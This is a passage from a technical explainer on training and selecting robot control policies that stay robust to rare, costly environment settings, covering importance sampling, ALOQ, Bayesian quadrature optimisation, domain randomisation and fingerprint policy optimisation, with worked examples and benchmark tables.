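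The main test was a modified version of mountain car, a standard task in which a car must learn when to drive forwards and when to drive backwards. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. An ordinary policy gradient method improved on normal episodes, which made up nearly all its data, but barely improved the average over all episodes. OFFER learned to simulate the rare event in about 80% of episodes when the policy could observe the event, and in about 90% when it couldn't. The 90% is close to the event's share of the average penalty, which would be 91% if the episodes were otherwise alike. When the policy couldn't observe the event, OFFER also caught up with the ordinary method on normal episodes, because what it learned in the rare ones carried over.

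Another version had four environment parameters, and the rare event occurred only when two of them were switched on together. OFFER learned to switch on both. In a robot arm task where a wall was occasionally nearby, OFFER found a safe policy but the ordinary method did not.

OFFER still needs the probabilities of the simulator's transitions under both p and q to calculate its weights. This is easy for the delivery robot, because the simulator draws the floor once per episode and then behaves the same way whichever distribution the floor came from. Everything in the weight cancels except p(θ)/q(θ). If q also changes what happens at later steps, the weight is a product of one ratio per step. Fifty ratios of 1.1 multiply to 117, and fifty of 0.9 to 0.005, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. Paul and colleagues criticise OFFER for this instability. The method also learns only from episodes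 it has drawn, so if an event initially occurred once in a million episodes, OFFER would probably have nothing to learn from for a very long time.

### Rarer events and more parameters

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng use "curse of rarity" to mean the scarcity of safety-critical events among a very large number of possible driving situations. Importance sampling becomes harder as the number of parameters grows, because a good sampling distribution q(θ) has to concentrate on a small region of a large space. *RADIUM* (2024), which looks for robot failures and repairs the policy that caused them, identifies this difficulty as the main weakness of existing methods.

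*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) describes the *cross-entropy method*, which approaches the rare region in stages. The engineer samples settings, keeps the chosen fraction that came closest to failure, fits a new sampling distribution to them, and repeats. To find combinations of mass and friction that make the delivery robot slide five metres, the search might first find some that make it slide one metre, then three. The fitted distribution can become too narrow and miss part of the failure region. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reduces this risk by mixing in a distribution that gives more probability to distant settings.

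These methods estimate how often a given system fails. A similar idea can be used to train policies. An algorithm by He and colleagues learns to predict which scenarios will make the current policy fail and selects those more often, while leaving every scenario some chance. It then resamples the collected data in proportion to p/q, which roughly restores the original frequencies. On two simulated tasks, stacking cubes and inserting pegs while random forces push the arm, the failure rate after 12 rounds was 2.34%, compared with 3.36% after the same number of rounds of training on randomly collected scenarios.

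Concentrating on failures can make a policy worse in ordinary conditions. In a small classification test, He and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size. The set with more varied rare cases raised accuracy from 45% to 77% on rare cases missing from the other set, but lowered accuracy on ordinary cases from 92% to 71%. Reweighting can't fully correct this because it can't add ordinary examples that nobody collected. For most of their robots, the researchers therefore keep the original policy for situations that look safe and switch to the specially trained one only when the predicted risk is high.

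In their 50 trials of picking up and placing a banana with a physical arm, the estimated failure rate was 3.7%, against 8.5% for a comparison policy that also switched between two controllers. But the weights were so uneven that the 50 trials carried about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones, which is too few to measure failure rates of a few per cent with any precision.

The same technique works when the rare event comes from the policy's own random choices instead of the environment. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often language models produce specified rare outputs, using a second language model as the sampling distribution. For events with a probability below one in ten million, its estimates were on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling with the same amount of computing, in the settings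 where the researchers could best check the answers.

### When random sampling is enough

None of these methods is necessary if simulator runs take little enough compute. A simulator that runs 4,096 copies of the loading hall at once, as in the quadruped training described earlier, would produce about 82 icy floors in every batch. The standard error of the fast speed's score would be about 11 points, far less than the 86-point gap between the fast and moderate speeds. However, 99.6% of such batches would still miss an event with a one-in-a-million probability.

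Random sampling also works when the rare settings don't reduce the return much. Paul and colleagues found that a method from 2000 by Williams and colleagues, which selects each setting deliberately, did no better than a simpler method that drew settings at random on two standard test problems without significant rare events. An engineer who doesn't know whether such an event exists can run a few candidate policies at the extremes of each parameter's range, including combinations of extremes, and compare the worst returns with the gaps between the policies' average scores. If a setting's loss, multiplied by its probability, is much smaller than those gaps, missing that setting won't change the choice of policy.

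## Searching with few simulator runs

Running thousands of simulators at once is impractical when a single run takes hours, as in the hip-implant study. An engineer who can make only perhaps a hundred runs needs to learn something from each one about untested combinations of policy and environment parameters. Black-box methods that fit a statistical model to the returns suit this situation, provided the policy has only a few adjustable parameters.

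### Gaussian processes

The usual model is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. It treats the return at every input as an unknown with a normal distribution and specifies how strongly any two of these unknowns are correlated. Similar inputs have highly correlated returns, so a run at one speed also reduces the uncertainty about the return at nearby speeds.

A function called the *kernel* gives the covariance between the returns at two inputs, x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential,

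k(x, x′) = s² exp(−Σ ((x_d − x′_d) / ℓ_d)²),

where the sum runs over the entries of x, s is the standard deviation of the return before any runs, and ℓ_d is the *lengthscale* of entry d. Two inputs that differ in one entry by one lengthscale have returns with a correlation of 0.37. At two lengthscales the correlation is only 0.02. A long lengthscale therefore means that the return changes slowly with that entry.

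Suppose the engineer has made n runs at inputs X, with returns y. If the prior mean is zero, the return at a new input x has a normal distribution with

mean = k(x, X) (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X) (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(X, x).

Here K is the n × n matrix of covariances between the tested inputs, and σ² is the variance of the simulator's noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed returns. The variance is small near tested inputs and rises back to s² far away from them. Because the variance doesn't depend on y, if the kernel is fixed, the engineer can work out how much a run would reduce the uncertainty before making the run.

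### Bayesian optimisation and Bayesian quadrature

*Bayesian optimisation* uses such a model to find the maximum of an expensive function. In each round it fits the model, scores every candidate with a cheap formula called an *acquisition function*, and runs the candidate with the highest score. The *upper confidence bound*, for example, is

predicted mean + κ × predicted standard deviation.

A candidate can score highly because its predicted return is high or still very uncertain, and κ sets the balance between the two. Another acquisition function, *expected improvement*, is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero.

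*Bayesian quadrature* uses the same kind of model to estimate an average or an integral. A weighted sum of jointly normal unknowns is normal, so a Gaussian process for f(π, θ) also gives a normal distribution for the expected return J(π). Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), in *Bayesian Quadrature*, credit Persi Diaconis and Anthony O'Hagan with popularising the idea in the late 1980s. They contrast it with random sampling, which converges slowly because it assumes almost nothing about the function. They say Bayesian quadrature converges quickly if its assumptions about the function are good, but can never be as general as random sampling.

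The two methods also measure uncertainty differently. A sample of identical dry runs shows no spread, but a Gaussian process still leaves the return on ice uncertain because nobody has simulated ice, and this uncertainty carries over into its estimate of the average return.

### ALOQ step by step

ALOQ, short for alternating optimisation and quadrature, is the method that Paul and colleagues used on the robot arm that could hit a wall or break a joint. It fits one Gaussian process to f over policies and environment parameters together. Each iteration then has six steps:

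1. Rescale the inputs and fit the Gaussian process to all runs so far.
2. Calculate the mean and variance of J(π) for the candidate policies.
3. Choose the policy with the highest upper confidence bound on J(π).
4. Choose the θ that would leave the least variance in that policy's J(π).
5. Run the simulator at this π and θ, and add the result to the data.
6. Find the tried policy with the highest estimated J(π), choose a θ for it as in step 4, and run the simulator again.

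If θ has possible values θ₁, θ₂, … with probabilities p(θ₁), p(θ₂), …, the mean and variance in step 2 are

μ(π) = Σᵢ p(θᵢ) E[f(π, θᵢ)],

σ²(π) = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(θᵢ) p(θⱼ) Cov[f(π, θᵢ), f(π, θⱼ)].

Both versions of the ALOQ paper give these formulas with equal weights instead of the probabilities. Equal weights are correct when the θᵢ are random draws from p(θ), as in the friction test with 50 posterior samples, but wrong for a list of settings with unequal probabilities, such as dry and icy floors. For continuous θ, ALOQ draws many values from p(θ) and averages the model's predictions, which takes far less computation than running the simulator.

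In step 4, the engineer might instead choose the θ whose return is most uncertain. Paul and colleagues tried this and it performed worse, because the most uncertain setting may contribute little to the average. Neither rule is designed specifically to find disastrous settings. A rare setting has a small weight in the variance, so ALOQ tends to simulate it only once little uncertainty remains about the common settings.

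The rescaling in step 1 helps the model represent rare disasters. The squared exponential kernel assumes that the return varies at the same rate everywhere, but the return may be nearly flat over most values of θ and then drop sharply where a collision becomes possible. ALOQ therefore uses what Paul and colleagues call *beta warping*. It scales each input to lie between 0 and 1, then passes it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, whose two parameters it learns from the data. With parameters 2 and 1, this function is x². Inputs of 0 and 0.1 end up 0.01 apart, while 0.9 and 1 end up 0.19 apart, so the modelled return can change much faster near 1.

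Step 6 guards against the lucky winners described in the last section. A policy may rank first only because the model has overestimated its average, and another run at an informative θ is likely to expose the error. This step uses half of the simulator budget.

### One iteration in the loading hall

The delivery robot's three speeds and two floors are few enough to work through an iteration by hand. Suppose that, before any runs, each of the six returns has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000. At a given speed, the returns on the two floors have a correlation of 0.5. On a given floor, the returns at neighbouring speeds have a correlation of 0.5, and those at the fast and cautious speeds have a correlation of 0.25. If both speed and floor differ, the correlation is the product of the two. The simulator has no noise, κ is 1.5, and the inputs need no warping.

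The engineer has already run all three speeds on a dry floor, with returns of 100, 90 and 60. On ice, the model predicts half of each speed's dry return, with a standard deviation of 1,000 × √(1 − 0.5²) = 866. Ice has a probability of 0.02, so it contributes 0.02 × 866 = 17.3 to the standard deviation of the average return.

| Speed | Predicted return on ice | Estimated average | Standard deviation | Upper confidence bound |
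|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50 | 99.0 | 17.3 | 125.0 |
| Moderate | 45 | 89.1 | 17.3 | 115.1 |
| Cautious | 30 | 59.4 | 17.3 | 85.4 |

Fast has the highest bound, so ALOQ chooses it. ALOQ then chooses ice, because a run on ice would remove all the remaining uncertainty about this speed, while repeating the dry run would remove none. The return is −5,000, which is 5,050 below the prediction.

This result also lowers the predictions for the other speeds, by half of the 5,050 points for moderate and a quarter for cautious.

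| Speed | Predicted return on ice | Estimated average | Standard deviation | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −5,000 (observed) | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Moderate | −2,480 | 38.6 | 15.0 | 61.1 |
| Cautious | −1,233 | 34.1 | 16.8 | 59.3 |

Moderate now has the highest estimated average, so the second run of the iteration tests it, again on ice. The return is −200, much better than predicted, and moderate's estimated average becomes 84.2. The estimate for cautious changes to about 57, with an upper confidence bound of 79.5. Because that bound is below 84.2, moderate remains the choice after five runs. Random sampling would need far more runs to be reasonably sure of including ice even once.

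If ALOQ used equal weights instead of the probabilities, the averages would be −2,450 for fast, −55 for moderate and 55 for cautious. It would then favour cautious, as if the floor were icy on half of all days.

Before any runs, the same rule would have chosen the dry floor. A dry run reduces the standard deviation of a speed's average from 990 to 17, while a run on ice reduces it only to 849.

The engineer could run all six combinations on a grid this small, but the method becomes useful when there are too many to run.

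### Tests on artificial functions

Paul and colleagues compared ALOQ with simpler methods on four artificial functions. Two of these, Branin and Hartmann 6, are standard test problems. Williams and colleagues had adapted them in 2000 by treating two of the inputs as environment parameters, with 12 and 49 possible settings respectively. Neither has significant rare events, so Paul and colleagues designed the other two functions, F-SRE1 and F-SRE2, to include them.

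The naive method is Bayesian optimisation with a model of J(π) alone. It draws θ at random for each run and treats the resulting variation as noise. The method of Williams and colleagues models f over both π and θ, as ALOQ does, but chooses the policy by expected improvement. The last three rows are versions of ALOQ, each missing one component. The table gives the true average of the final policy, taking the median over 20 repetitions. Lower is better for Branin, and higher is better for the others.

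| Method | Branin | Hartmann 6 | F-SRE1 | F-SRE2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 330 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 2.41 |
| Naive | 646 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 1.92 |
| Williams and colleagues | 571 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.92 |
| ALOQ with random θ | 348 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 1.92 |
| ALOQ without warping | 328 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 2.26 |
| ALOQ without re-testing | 326 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 2.41 |

F-SRE2 shows how a rare event changes the best policy. The policy is a single number π between −2 and 2. When |θ| is at least 0.2, the policy affects the return only through sin²π, which is highest at π = ±1.57. The remaining settings have a combined probability of about 4%, but there the return includes a term as large as 40 cos(2π). This term averages 0.8 cos(2π) over all settings, so the part of the average that depends on the policy is

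sin²π + 0.8 cos(2π) = 0.5 + 0.3 cos(2π),

which is highest at π = 0. The average return ranges from 1.81 for the worst policy to 2.41 for the best. The naive method and that of Williams and colleagues, with medians of 1.92, ended up much closer to the worst.

Modelling θ and choosing it deliberately helped less on the two standard test functions. On Branin, modelling θ nearly halved the naive method's cost, but choosing θ deliberately rather than at random added little. On Hartmann 6, ALOQ was only slightly ahead of the naive method, and its results varied widely, with the middle half of its runs between 0.21 and 1.01.

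The earlier claim that the method of Williams and colleagues did no better than choosing θ at random holds only for Branin. On Hartmann 6, their method had the highest median, and ALOQ with random θ had the lowest.

The value of each component depends on the problem. Choosing θ deliberately was essential on both functions with rare events, and warping improved results further. Re-testing did not help on any of the four functions, but it did help with the robot arm. Without it, the median cost rose from 8.9 to 74.1 when the arm had to avoid a wall, and from 7.7 to 17.1 when a joint could break.

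### A six-legged robot with damaged legs

The largest ALOQ experiment used a simulated hexapod that had to cross a finish line within five seconds. Each of the two front and two back legs independently had a 10% chance of being shortened and a 5% chance of being missing, which gives the 81 damage states mentioned earlier. The robot was intact with probability 0.85⁴, or 52%, so damage was common even though most individual damage states were rare.

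The robot's gait had 36 parameters, too many for ALOQ to search directly, so Paul and colleagues searched an existing archive of 12,514 gaits instead. The archive describes each gait by six numbers, the fraction of time each foot spends on the ground. Pairing every gait with each of the 81 damage states still gives about a million possible runs.

ALOQ found a gait with a much higher expected return than the one found by the version that drew damage states at random. On a damaged robot, ALOQ's gait had an expected return of 77.7, compared with 65.5 for the gait that was best on an intact robot. A failed crossing scored 0 and a successful one scored 100 plus 50 times the speed in metres per second, so ALOQ's gait must have failed at least 22% of the time on a damaged robot, and the other gait at least 34%. The archive limits how good the result can be because it contains the best gaits for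 an intact robot, and may not include a gait that works well only with a missing leg.

A damaged robot could also search for a new gait, as the archive's creators intended. Paul and colleagues propose ALOQ's gait as a better one to use until that search succeeds.

They also tested both gaits on a physical hexapod. To save physical trials, they first repeated the search with damage limited to the two back legs. ALOQ's gait again did better than the one tuned to an intact robot, although the paper gives no figures for the difference. Both gaits did worse than in simulation. With no damage, the simulated robot travelled more than 1 m with either gait, but the real one never got beyond 0.75 m. Averaging over leg damage did not correct the simulator's other errors. Paul and colleagues responded with an extension that mixes simulated and physical trials.

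### Computing cost and missing guarantees

The time needed to fit a Gaussian process to n runs grows as n³, so doubling the number of runs makes each update take about eight times as long. This hardly matters for a few hundred runs that each take an hour, but it rules out the method for fast simulators that produce millions of episodes, because fitting the model would take more computing than the runs it saves.

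Expected improvement adds computation when the objective is an average, because the best result so far is uncertain and the calculation has to pair every tried policy with every setting of θ. With 100 tried policies and 81 settings, it requires 8,100 predictions and a covariance matrix with over 65 million entries. This made the method of Williams and colleagues much slower than ALOQ, and Paul and colleagues could not run it beyond 100 data points on F-SRE2.

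The number of policy parameters is another limit. The policies in these tests had between one and six search dimensions. Each added dimension spreads the tested points further apart, so a model based on similarity needs many more runs to cover the space, and far too many for a neural network with thousands of weights.

There is no proof that ALOQ eventually finds the best policy. Existing proofs for upper confidence bounds assume a fixed kernel, while ALOQ relearns its lengthscales and warping after every iteration. The proofs for Bayesian quadrature that Paul and colleagues cite don't cover methods that choose their own test points. Paul and colleagues expected that choosing points deliberately would only speed up convergence, but their evidence is experimental.

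### Choosing the policy and the setting together

ALOQ chooses a policy first and only then a θ at which to run it. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization with Expensive Integrands*, argue that rules of this kind can waste runs, and propose choosing both at once. Their method, *Bayesian quadrature optimisation*, picks the pair (π, θ) with the highest *value of information*:

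V(π, θ) = E[highest estimated J after the run] − highest estimated J now.

In the loading hall, after the three dry runs, the highest estimated average is 99. A run on ice at either the fast or the moderate speed is expected to raise that figure by about 0.55 points, because the result could change which of the two speeds has the highest estimate. The expected increase is only 0.02 points for a run on ice at the cautious speed, and zero for another dry run at any speed. This rule is the best possible under the model if the engineer has only one run left before deciding.

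It still depends on the model. The true benefit of testing the fast speed on ice is about 86 points, the difference between choosing the moderate speed and choosing the fast one. The calculated value is so low because a return of −5,000 is almost six standard deviations below the prediction. Paul and colleagues expected Bayesian quadrature optimisation to fail on significant rare events without something like warping, but they didn't test this.

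Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier also found a flaw in the rule of Williams and colleagues when there are finitely many policies. Suppose each of the three speeds has been simulated once, in dry conditions. Because every speed has been tried, none can beat the best tried speed, so the expected improvement is zero for all three. If the program breaks ties by always choosing the first speed on its list, it may never simulate the others on ice.

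Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier proved that the expected return of the policy their method chooses approaches the best possible as the number of runs grows. The proof assumes finitely many values of θ and a known kernel. In their experiments, the method clearly outperformed that of Williams and colleagues on the Branin problem, where the 12 settings had probabilities between 3.75% and 17.5%. They also used it to divide 6,000 shared bicycles among four groups of stations in a simulation of New York, with total demand as the environment parameter. The method's advantage was largest when the simulator was noisy or the return varied smoothly with θ. It worked for problems with up to seven dimensions.

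### When the distribution comes from a few samples

These methods treat p(θ) as known. If the engineer has only n observed values of θ, the policy with the best average over those values may do worse in deployment. *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang, 2021) presents a distributionally robust version of Bayesian quadrature optimisation for this case, first published in 2020. It looks for the policy with the best average under the least favourable reweighting of the n samples, where the chi-squared divergence from equal weights is at most a radius ρ. As with Kim and Sreenath's budget, a radius of zero gives the ordinary average and a large radius gives the worst case. Here, the worst case requires a radius of (n − 1)/2, or 4.5 for ten samples.

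In tests on artificial functions, the ordinary method found policies with a higher sample average, while the robust method's policies did better when the samples were reweighted unfavourably, as their objectives imply. Choosing θ at random slowed both methods or kept them from converging.

Reweighting cannot add a setting that is missing from the samples. If the engineer's ten recorded days were all dry, the fast speed still looks best however those days are weighted. Ramazyan and Derkach (2026), in *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation*, describe more recent methods that use the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. With this distance, the plausible distributions can include unseen values close to the observed ones. Their own method averages the predictions of several Gaussian processes with different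 kernels and gives a policy higher priority where the kernels disagree. It assumes the engineer can observe θ but not set it, which fits trials on a real machine better than a simulator with adjustable settings.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures Using Randomized GP-UCB-based Algorithms under Input Uncertainty* (Inatsu, 2025) fills some of the gaps in ALOQ's theory. Its single algorithm handles averages, CVaR and several other objectives, whether or not the engineer can set θ during the search. Earlier guarantees for upper confidence bounds required a multiplier κ that keeps growing with the number of runs, which makes the search explore too much in practice. Inatsu instead draws κ² at random from a fixed distribution in every round. With 1,000 combinations of policy and setting, κ is typically about 4, compared with the 1.5 that Paul and colleagues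 used for the robot arm. For many objectives, including the average, Inatsu proves that the expected loss per round shrinks towards zero if the kernel is known and meets standard conditions.

Few engineers know the right kernel, and a wrong one can hide a rare event. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a loss function that has a narrow ridge of high losses at one value of the environment parameter. A model with a lengthscale of 0.04 along that parameter detects the ridge, but one with a lengthscale of 3 smooths it away and recommends nearly the worst design. The usual check of how well a model fits all the data may not reveal the problem, because most runs lie far from the ridge, where the smooth model fits well.

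The algorithm keeps a list of candidate models. It runs the simulator where the optimistic and pessimistic candidates differ most, and discards a model once its accumulated errors are too large for its own uncertainty to explain. The candidates tend to make similar predictions for ordinary conditions, so the runs concentrate on rare ones. Finally, it recommends the tested design with the best CVaR under the least favourable remaining model. In a test with one correct model and two that were too smooth, it discarded the smooth ones after medians of 4 and 13 runs. On the ridge function it found nearly the best design, while the rival methods, which selected or averaged models by their overall fit, did not.

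Margraf and colleagues then took candidate models from related tasks. To choose operating conditions for a chemical reactor, they used models of smaller reactors, which lose heat more easily and so understate the risk of overheating. Their algorithm found better conditions than competing algorithms did, and better settings for a program that solves logic problems. On a robot pushing task, it only matched the best competing algorithm, and a model built from scratch did better than both. The algorithm's guarantee holds only if one of the candidate models is correct, and the bound on its losses grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

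These algorithms optimise CVaR, but the same modelling error affects an average over θ whenever the model smooths away a significant event. For problems with several goals, such as speed and energy use, *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) starts from the same decision theory that justifies minimising the average loss for a single goal.

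## Training large neural policies

ALOQ's Gaussian process can handle a gait with six search dimensions, but not a neural network with thousands of weights. Engineers usually train such networks with policy gradient methods. Domain randomisation changes these methods only by varying θ between episodes.

### Domain randomisation as gradient ascent

Let ∇ stand for the list of derivatives with respect to the network's weights. Because p(θ) doesn't depend on the weights, the gradient of the average return is the average of the gradients:

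∇J(π) = Σ p(θ) ∇f(π, θ).

The engineer can estimate this average by sampling. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw N settings θ₁, …, θ_N from the training distribution q(θ).
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each of the N simulators, choosing actions partly at random.
3. For each episode, estimate ∇f(π, θᵢ), the change in the weights that would make actions with better-than-usual results more likely.
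4. Average the N estimates and move the weights a small distance in that direction.

If q(θ) equals p(θ), the average step points along ∇J(π), so domain randomisation is stochastic gradient ascent on the expected return. Setting every θᵢ to the best guess θ̂ gives ordinary training on a nominal simulator. Updating the policy using only the worst episodes gives EPOpt.

A policy trained this way is protected against bad settings only through their share of the average, and a setting missing from a batch contributes nothing to that step. In the loading hall, 82% of batches of ten floors contain no ice. In all of those batches, the fast speed scores higher than the moderate one, even though it is 86 points worse on average.

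### A quadruped trained in 4,096 simulators

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz give a typical current recipe. They trained their quadruped's network with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a policy gradient method that discourages large changes in the policy's behaviour at each update. Training took 5,000 updates, using the 4,096 parallel simulators mentioned earlier. The main random quantities were:

| Quantity | Range |
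|---|---|
| Foot friction | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Mass of each link | 0.8 to 1.3 times the default |
| Centre of mass | moved by up to 2.5 cm |
| Starting position of the body | moved by up to 0.5 m |
| Starting velocity of the body | changed by up to 0.25 m/s |
| Random shoves | up to 1 m/s, every 10 to 15 seconds |
| Commanded forward speed | −2 to 3 m/s, redrawn every 0.3 to 10 seconds |

Only the first three rows list environment parameters in the sense used here. The other rows list variations in the starting state, the disturbances and the task. The simulated ground also became higher and rougher as the robot got better at following commands.

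Dowdy and Chagas Vaz did not train a second policy without randomisation, so their study can't show how much randomisation helped. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents software for training robots in simulation, makes this comparison for a drone balancing a pendulum. One policy trained with fixed parameters, and the other with the mass, inertia and motor response times each scaled by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 that was redrawn every ten episodes. On 1,000 test episodes with random parameters, the fixed policy averaged 440 and the randomised one 643.

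However, the fixed policy's test score was slightly above its training average of 428, so the varied parameters didn't obviously hurt it. The randomised policy may have learned the task better, and robustness may explain only part of the gap.

### Rare settings in a large batch

A batch of 4,096 independent floors contains about 82 icy ones, and usually between 64 and 100, so ice gets roughly its correct weight. A setting with a probability of 0.01% appears only 0.41 times per batch on average. About 66% of batches don't contain it, 27% contain it once and 6% contain it more than once. When it appears once, it makes up 1/4,096 of the batch, which is 2.4 times its true share.

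These errors cancel over many updates if each step is proportional to the estimated gradient. Suppose that driving fast instead of at a moderate speed gains 10 points on ordinary floors but loses 200,000 on a floor with a probability of 0.01%, so that it loses 10 points on average. Driving fast looks 10 points better in a batch without that floor and 39 points worse in a batch with one such floor. Proportional steps therefore gradually slow the robot down. If every step had the same length, the robot would end up driving fast, because two thirds of the steps would speed it up.

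Widely used methods fall between these extremes. TRPO usually changes the policy by as much as its limit allows. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz adjusted the learning rate during training to keep each change in the policy near a target size. Both choices make training more stable, but they also reduce the influence of rare, very large losses. This may be one reason TRPO failed on the robot arm with the breakable joint.

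The number of different settings also depends on how often the simulator redraws θ. If it redrew all 4,096 floors before each of the 5,000 updates, the 0.01% setting would appear about 2,000 times. If it drew the floors once and kept them, there would be a 66% chance that the setting never appeared. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz don't state how often they redrew friction and mass. In either case, their friction range goes no lower than 0.4, so no batch would include the loading hall's ice, which has a coefficient of 0.1.

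### Training on a different distribution

An engineer can make a rare setting common by giving it a higher probability in q(θ) than in p(θ). Unless each episode then carries an importance weight, the gradient estimate is biased, because training now climbs a different average:

J_q(π) = Σ q(θ) f(π, θ).

The result is the best policy for q(θ), which may not be the best policy for p(θ). In the loading hall, the moderate speed is best whenever the probability of ice is between 0.21% and 10.7%, so training with ice on 10% of floors would still lead to the right speed while putting five times as much ice in each batch. Training with ice on half the floors would lead to the cautious speed, which earns 24.4 points less per delivery.

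*Fingerprint policy optimisation* (FPO), which Paul and colleagues introduced in 2019, leaves this bias uncorrected but tries to choose a q(θ) for which it does more good than harm. It picks a new training distribution before every update and judges the choice by the true average return, J(π), of the policy that results. Let ψ stand for the numbers that define q(θ), such as the probability of ice. Each iteration has five steps:

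1. Choose ψ.
2. Run episodes with θ drawn from the corresponding q(θ), and use them for one ordinary policy gradient update.
3. Run the new policy in fresh episodes and estimate its J(π) under p(θ).
4. Record ψ, a short description of the old policy and the new policy's J(π).
5. Refit a Gaussian process that predicts the next J(π) from ψ and the description of the current policy.

The next iteration chooses ψ from these predictions, for example by the upper confidence bound.

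If a single update took the delivery robot all the way to the best speed for the chosen q(θ), training without ice would produce the fast speed and an average return of −2. Training with 5% ice would produce the moderate speed and a return of 84.2, and training with 50% ice the cautious speed and 59.8. Once the Gaussian process had learned how these returns depend on the amount of ice, FPO would choose 5%. Real updates are much smaller. While the robot is still driving far too fast, even training with 50% ice improves the policy by slowing the robot down, and it does so more reliably than a batch with hardly any ice. The best training distribution can therefore change as the policy improves.

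### A short description of a large network

The Gaussian process can't take thousands of network weights as inputs, so FPO replaces them with a *fingerprint*, a short summary of what the policy does. Paul and colleagues tested two versions. The *state fingerprint* fits a normal distribution to the states the robot visits and adds the number of updates so far. The *action fingerprint* does the same with the actions the policy takes.

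Two very different networks can have similar fingerprints, but the fingerprint only has to help predict which ψ will work well next. The number of updates alone wasn't enough as a fingerprint, because the Gaussian process then modelled all the variation in J(π) as noise.

Measuring J(π) after every update requires extra episodes. If θ has a few possible values, FPO runs at least one episode at each and weights the returns by p(θ). That means at least two episodes for the two floors of the loading hall and 81 for the damage states of the six-legged robot. For continuous parameters, FPO uses numerical integration, which chooses the test values systematically. With 15 values per parameter, a full grid needs 15 episodes for one parameter and about 759,000 for five. Paul and colleagues argue that θ usually has few dimensions in practice, though there are exceptions such as the spacecraft with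 43 uncertain parameters.

"Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning" (FPO) rejects importance weighting as a way to estimate the expected return J(π) with less computation, partly because the weights would require the simulator's transition probabilities. They don't require them when the simulator draws the environment parameters θ once per episode, since the correct weight is then p(θ)/q(θ). The paper's other objection is stronger. FPO chooses q(θ) to improve the next policy, and that distribution isn't guaranteed to give a precise estimate of J(π).

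### Three tests with rare events

Paul and colleagues tested FPO on three simulated tasks, using TRPO for the policy updates. In *cliff walker*, the agent moves along a line and receives a reward equal to its position at each step. The cliff is at 1 + θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and larger values are more likely. Falling subtracts 5,000 points and ends the episode. The chance that the cliff is closer than 1 + x is x², so an agent that settles at 1.1 falls in about 1% of episodes. An agent that settles at 1.3 falls in 9% and loses an average of 450 points per episode to falls, which is about the entire return of the best policies.

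In *half-cheetah*, the target speed for a two-legged running robot is normally 2, but in 2% of cases it is 4 and comes with a large bonus. In *ant*, a four-legged robot that exceeds a speed of 2 has a 5% chance of damage, which brings a large penalty and ends the episode.

The table gives the median expected return over ten training runs. UCB is the upper confidence bound, and FITBO is a rule that chooses the ψ expected to give the most information about the best achievable return.

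| Method | Cliff walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO, UCB, state fingerprint | 442 | 5,464 | 674 |
| FPO, UCB, action fingerprint | 433 | 5,232 | 519 |
| FPO, FITBO, state fingerprint | 444 | 3,187 | 704 |
| FPO, FITBO, action fingerprint | 438 | 4,091 | 533 |
| Ordinary training, θ drawn from p(θ) | −136 | 1,071 | −1,669 |
| Random ψ before each update | 359 | 2,133 | 576 |
| Every θ simulated and weighted | – | 2,796 | 273 |
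| EPOpt | 282 | 4,066 | −1,607 |
| OFFER | – | 1,097 | – |
| ALOQ | 57 | – | – |

A dash means that Paul and colleagues could not or did not run the method. ALOQ, for example, already performed poorly on cliff walker, where the policy has 47 parameters. EPOpt optimises return on the worst episodes rather than the average, so its scores don't show how well it met its objective. On half-cheetah the rare event was favourable, so Paul and colleagues reversed EPOpt to train on the best fifth of episodes. It then approached FPO's return but needed about five times as many samples.

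On half-cheetah, ordinary training ignored the rare fast target and settled near a speed of 2. FPO used the fast target in half of its episodes at first and about 60% later, and its policies' speeds ranged from 2 to 4. Simulating both targets and weighting them correctly reached only about half of FPO's return, even though every batch then included the fast target. Missing the rare event therefore can't be the whole explanation for ordinary training's result. A speed near 2 is probably a local optimum, where a slightly faster robot loses reward in most episodes and gains too little in the rest. An unbiased gradient would keep the policy there, while a batch with many fast targets could push it past that speed.

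On the ant task, by contrast, ordinary training and EPOpt improved at first, but their average returns fell sharply after about 750 updates, once the robot learned to run at speeds above 2. EPOpt's failure is surprising because it trains on the worst episodes, which gives damage extra weight whenever it occurs. Paul and colleagues attribute both failures to damage occurring too rarely during training.

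Choosing ψ at random before each update worked nearly as well as FPO on ant. FPO's choices stayed near a damage rate of 50%, which is also the average of the random choices. Paul and colleagues then trained with the rate fixed at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%. All five versions eventually matched FPO, though they learned much more slowly at the start. If running faster than 2 is a bad choice at a damage rate of 5%, it's also a bad choice at any higher rate. The biased distributions therefore have the same best policy as the true one, so the bias doesn't reduce final performance.

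An engineer who knows which event to oversample can thus try a fixed rate before building something as complex as FPO. A fixed rate may work less well on half-cheetah, where random choices of ψ did much worse, but Paul and colleagues report fixed rates only for ant. When they removed the penalty for falling from cliff walker, ordinary training became far more stable, but FPO still did better. Choosing the training distribution can therefore help even without a significant rare event.

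### Ranges that change during training

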